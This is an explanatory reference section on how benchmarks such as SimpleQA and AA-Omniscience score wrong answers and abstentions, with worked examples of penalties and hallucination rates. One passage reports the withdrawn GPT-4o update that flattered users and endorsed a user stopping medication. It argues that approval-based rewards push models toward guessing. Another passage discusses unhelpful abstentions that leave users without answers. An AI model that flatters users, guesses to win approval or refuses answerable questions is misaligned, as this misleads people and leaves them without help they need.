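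In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini gave 2 fewer correct answers and 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o4-mini. It therefore scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 4% of the credit for a correct one (2/49). It avoided 24.5 errors for each correct answer lost, compared with 7.5 in the most favourable of Wei and colleagues' four comparisons. However, Wei and colleagues changed only the reward, while OpenAI's two models differ in many ways.

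### OpenAI's ranking of outcomes

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). Without the hedged answers, the order is right answer, no answer, wrong answer, which is the order that defines an abstention-aware reward.

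The ranking orders the outcomes but doesn't specify how far apart they are, so it doesn't determine when a model should abstain. Suppose the five outcomes score 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −2, and q is the probability that the model's answer is correct. A confident answer then scores 3q − 2 on average and a hedged one q − 0.5. The best policy is to abstain when q is below 50%, hedge between 50% and 75%, and answer confidently above that. If a confident error scored −5 instead of −2, the ranking would be the same, but the model should hedge up to 90%. OpenAI asks for more caution and clearer expressions of doubt when a mistake could cause serious harm, which amounts to a larger penalty.

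*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems. The Model Spec's ranking is therefore an aim, and OpenAI may or may not use a training reward that follows the same order.

OpenAI's examples also show that it considers some abstentions unacceptable. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, both "I can't answer that" and a guess that it looks like ibuprofen break the guidelines. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name. On a hard mathematics problem, "This question is too hard for me" is also a violation, while an account of failed attempts with an offer to continue has only minor issues. A reward that gives every abstention 0 points would score the acceptable and unacceptable ones the same.

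### How AA-Omniscience scores an abstention

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, built *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that penalises errors. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the answers.

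One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that it would need to check a table counts as not attempted. With c, p, i and a for the numbers of answers in these four categories, the main score is

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

This is the truthfulness score from earlier sections with a fourth category for partially correct answers. These earn 0, the same as abstentions, although an engineer would probably prefer a partially correct answer such as "25" to no answer.

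Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate differently from the rest of this reference:

AA hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. On the SimpleQA figures, it would be 33% for GPT-5-mini (26/78) and 99% for o4-mini (75/76).

TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for that model by this definition. Artificial Analysis lists the model's accuracy as 54%, so it was wrong on about 42% of all questions (91% of the remaining 46%), not 91%.

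The table shows results for four models from the original 2025 test. Jackson and colleagues report accuracy for all four, hallucination rates for three, and the net score for Claude 4.1 Opus. The other figures are calculated from these using the formulas.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | AA hallucination rate | Net score | Correct share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 44% |
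| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four models. It gave far fewer wrong answers because it answered far fewer questions, and the answers it did give were no less likely to be wrong than GPT-5's. Jackson and colleagues describe Haiku as more reliable than models of similar accuracy that guess more, which is true across all questions but not necessarily of each answer.

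A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models tested. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say it rarely matters, since even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. Still, most of these models would have scored higher by never answering, even though the prompt stated that abstaining was better than being wrong.

Later Google models suggest that a developer can reduce these errors with little loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis reported 56% accuracy and a net score of 16 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 55% and 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 40% of questions to 22%.

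### The most accurate model can have a high hallucination rate

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it, so its results can't be compared with earlier ones. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

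Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrong and abstained or gave partially correct answers on the other 10%. Its AA hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrong, was therefore about 69% (22/32).

Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Counting only right and wrong answers, Carbon was right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable. Carbon gave 9 fewer correct answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than Fable, so it is the better choice if the penalty for an error is more than about half the credit for a correct answer. Caution doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two models also differ in knowledge.

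Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It wasn't among the top three by net score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Compared with Carbon, it gave at least 10 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and avoided at most two or three errors. Argon would be preferable only if the penalty for an error were at least roughly four times the credit for a correct answer. Argon made errors less often than Carbon, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model "least likely to hallucinate", apparently because Carbon had the highest net score.

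A low rate can also come from a model that knows very little. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the older question set of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model may recognise its limits more easily. A model that knows no Māori, for example, can decline every question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to judge each case. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

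Artificial Analysis counts both accuracy and hallucination rate in its general ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. A model that always abstained would earn 5 of these 15 points. Including the hallucination rate partly meets Kalai and colleagues' request that the main scoreboards penalise guessing, instead of leaving that to separate tests.

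However, a model's score on this combination may not rise when it learns answers to questions it used to decline. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to one such question in every 100 it was asked. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 69% to 71%, because its 22 wrong answers would be a share of the 31 questions it didn't answer correctly instead of 32. The gain of 0.10 index points and the loss of 0.11 would roughly cancel. The net score avoids this problem because replacing an abstention with a correct answer always adds a point.

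These rankings change quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists several newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

### A shorter answer is not always a more careful one

Laboratories sometimes report factual error rates in system cards, the technical reports they publish with their models. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes an addendum to the system card for GPT-6 Luna, which runs the free version of ChatGPT. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated the model to give shorter, less flattering answers. The new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart.

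On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, the average response became 12% shorter. The score, which OpenAI adjusts for length, fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder questions.

Training that removes doubtful claims makes answers shorter and more accurate. Luna's answers became shorter but less accurate, so whatever OpenAI changed did not, on balance, make the model leave out its least certain claims. A rise in errors could mean that the model abstained less often, knew less or dropped useful qualifications. Counting correct answers, errors and abstentions separately would help distinguish these explanations.

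### Would users rather have a confident answer?

A laboratory that trains its model to abstain may lose users to a competitor whose model always answers. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o makes this worry plausible. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter its users. According to Infobae, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to immediate ratings such as thumbs up, which moved the model towards supportive but insincere answers. One user said that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking a medicine.

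Ratings of this kind could also discourage abstention. Suppose users approve of every answer they believe, notice only 30% of false ones and approve of half of all abstentions. A false answer would then get approval 70% of the time, compared with 50% for "I don't know". A reward based on these ratings would favour guessing even more strongly than an accuracy-only reward, which gives nothing for a false answer.

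The GPT-4o case is only indirect evidence about abstention because it concerned flattery, but it shows that a developer can decide that users' immediate approval is a poor guide to what serves them. People who are accountable for mistakes may prefer caution from the start. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, which is written for journalists, suggests that a newsroom might prefer a model that says "I don't know" to one that confidently makes things up. On the Google benchmark it describes, GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions and answered 64.3% of the rest correctly. It was therefore wrong on about 31% of all questions, so a journalist would still have to check its answers.

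Preferences also depend on the task. When GPT-5 judged the cautious answers from HALT, it usually preferred them for biographies but not for mathematics, medicine or code. A person who has to act on the answer may have different preferences.

### When no answer is also costly

Abstaining often leaves the user worse off, which most of the experiments ignore by scoring an abstention as 0. Someone who has swallowed the wrong tablets and gets "I don't know" has lost time and may have nobody else to ask.

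The scoring rule can account for this harm by penalizing abstention. With the ternary reward, scoring an abstention at −0.5 instead of 0 lowers the confidence needed to answer from 50% to 25%. Urgency is therefore a reason to answer at lower confidence, but it doesn't justify a blind guess. Urgency can also make errors more harmful, since a wrong dose may be worse than none. If an error loses 3 points and an abstention loses 0.5, the threshold is 62.5%, above the ordinary 50%.

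A model that lacks the answer can often say something more useful than "I don't know". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gets dizzy and can't see after standing up quickly. The recommended reply explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure typically causes this, suggests standing up slowly and advises seeing a doctor if the symptoms are severe or frequent. It leaves out only the claim the model can't support, that this drop is what happened to the user, and a reply that states this as a definite diagnosis breaks OpenAI's guidelines.

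How much useful information a model withholds also depends on how well it chooses which questions to decline. GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA withheld few correct answers, since the extra guesses it made when told to answer were rarely right. The small medical models in *Honesty over Accuracy* chose less well, often declining questions that the accuracy-only version got right.

### One penalty cannot suit every use

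In AA-Omniscience's scoring, one error cancels one correct answer. Other penalties would change its ranking. The table shows this for the two models above, using their estimated shares of right and wrong answers.

| Error penalty λ | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58 | 66 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 5 | 36 | −42 |

A novelist looking for ideas might accept the first row and choose Fable. Artificial Analysis (2025) makes a similar point about coding, where a failed attempt can still be useful because a programmer can run the code, see that it fails and keep the parts that work. Its test of legal work is much stricter and gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement.

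This is a good objection to any single penalty for wrong answers, including the penalty of zero that an accuracy-only reward sets. A zero penalty suits users who can discard errors without effort or harm. A developer who doesn't know how people will use a model can avoid fixing the penalty in advance by training the model to report its confidence or to answer only when its confidence meets a stated threshold, although both methods work less well on unfamiliar questions.

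### Errors that abstention does not catch

Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% of the questions although it was instructed to answer only if confident. Either it was confident in those answers, or it was unsure and answered anyway. An error penalty can directly correct answering while unsure. It can correct confident errors only if training improves the model's estimate of q, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to abstain. In Asaria and colleagues' experiments, more than a third of all items were wrong answers that couldn't be identified from the model's own confidence.

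This limits what abstention can achieve, but the errors it can prevent are still worth preventing. The remaining errors may become more dangerous, because users who often see a model abstain may trust its answers more. With Carbon's results, about 1 in 14 of the answers graded right or wrong would still be wrong, and those answers may look no different from the correct ones.

### Looking up the answer instead

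Retrieval, the use of search or stored documents, can turn a wrong answer into a right one, whereas abstention only removes it. Wei and colleagues tested Llama with and without documents. For the accuracy-only model, documents added about 15 correct answers per 100 questions and removed about as many errors. Without documents, the abstention-aware reward removed 43 errors but lost about 6 correct answers. Retrieval is therefore better for a user who mainly needs an answer, and abstention for one who mainly needs to avoid a false one. Combining the two gave the best net score because the documents often lacked the answer or the model misread them, and the model could then abstain.

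Under OpenAI's guidelines, a model should search for an answer first when it can. If a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the model should look it up. Giving a precise 2022 census figure from memory is a violation because the figure is probably out of date. If the user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin" (a string of characters computed from the word), the model should recommend a tool that calculates it, since the model is unlikely to have memorised the result.

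AA-Omniscience tests models without tools, so its error rates may overstate those of a product that searches the web. Jackson and colleagues argue that knowledge still matters with search, because a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing. They add that a cheap model that can detect when it lacks an answer can pass difficult questions to a search tool. An abstention would then start a search instead of ending the conversation. This doesn't help with confident errors, because a model that has high confidence in a wrong date won't look it up unless the developer makes it search every time.
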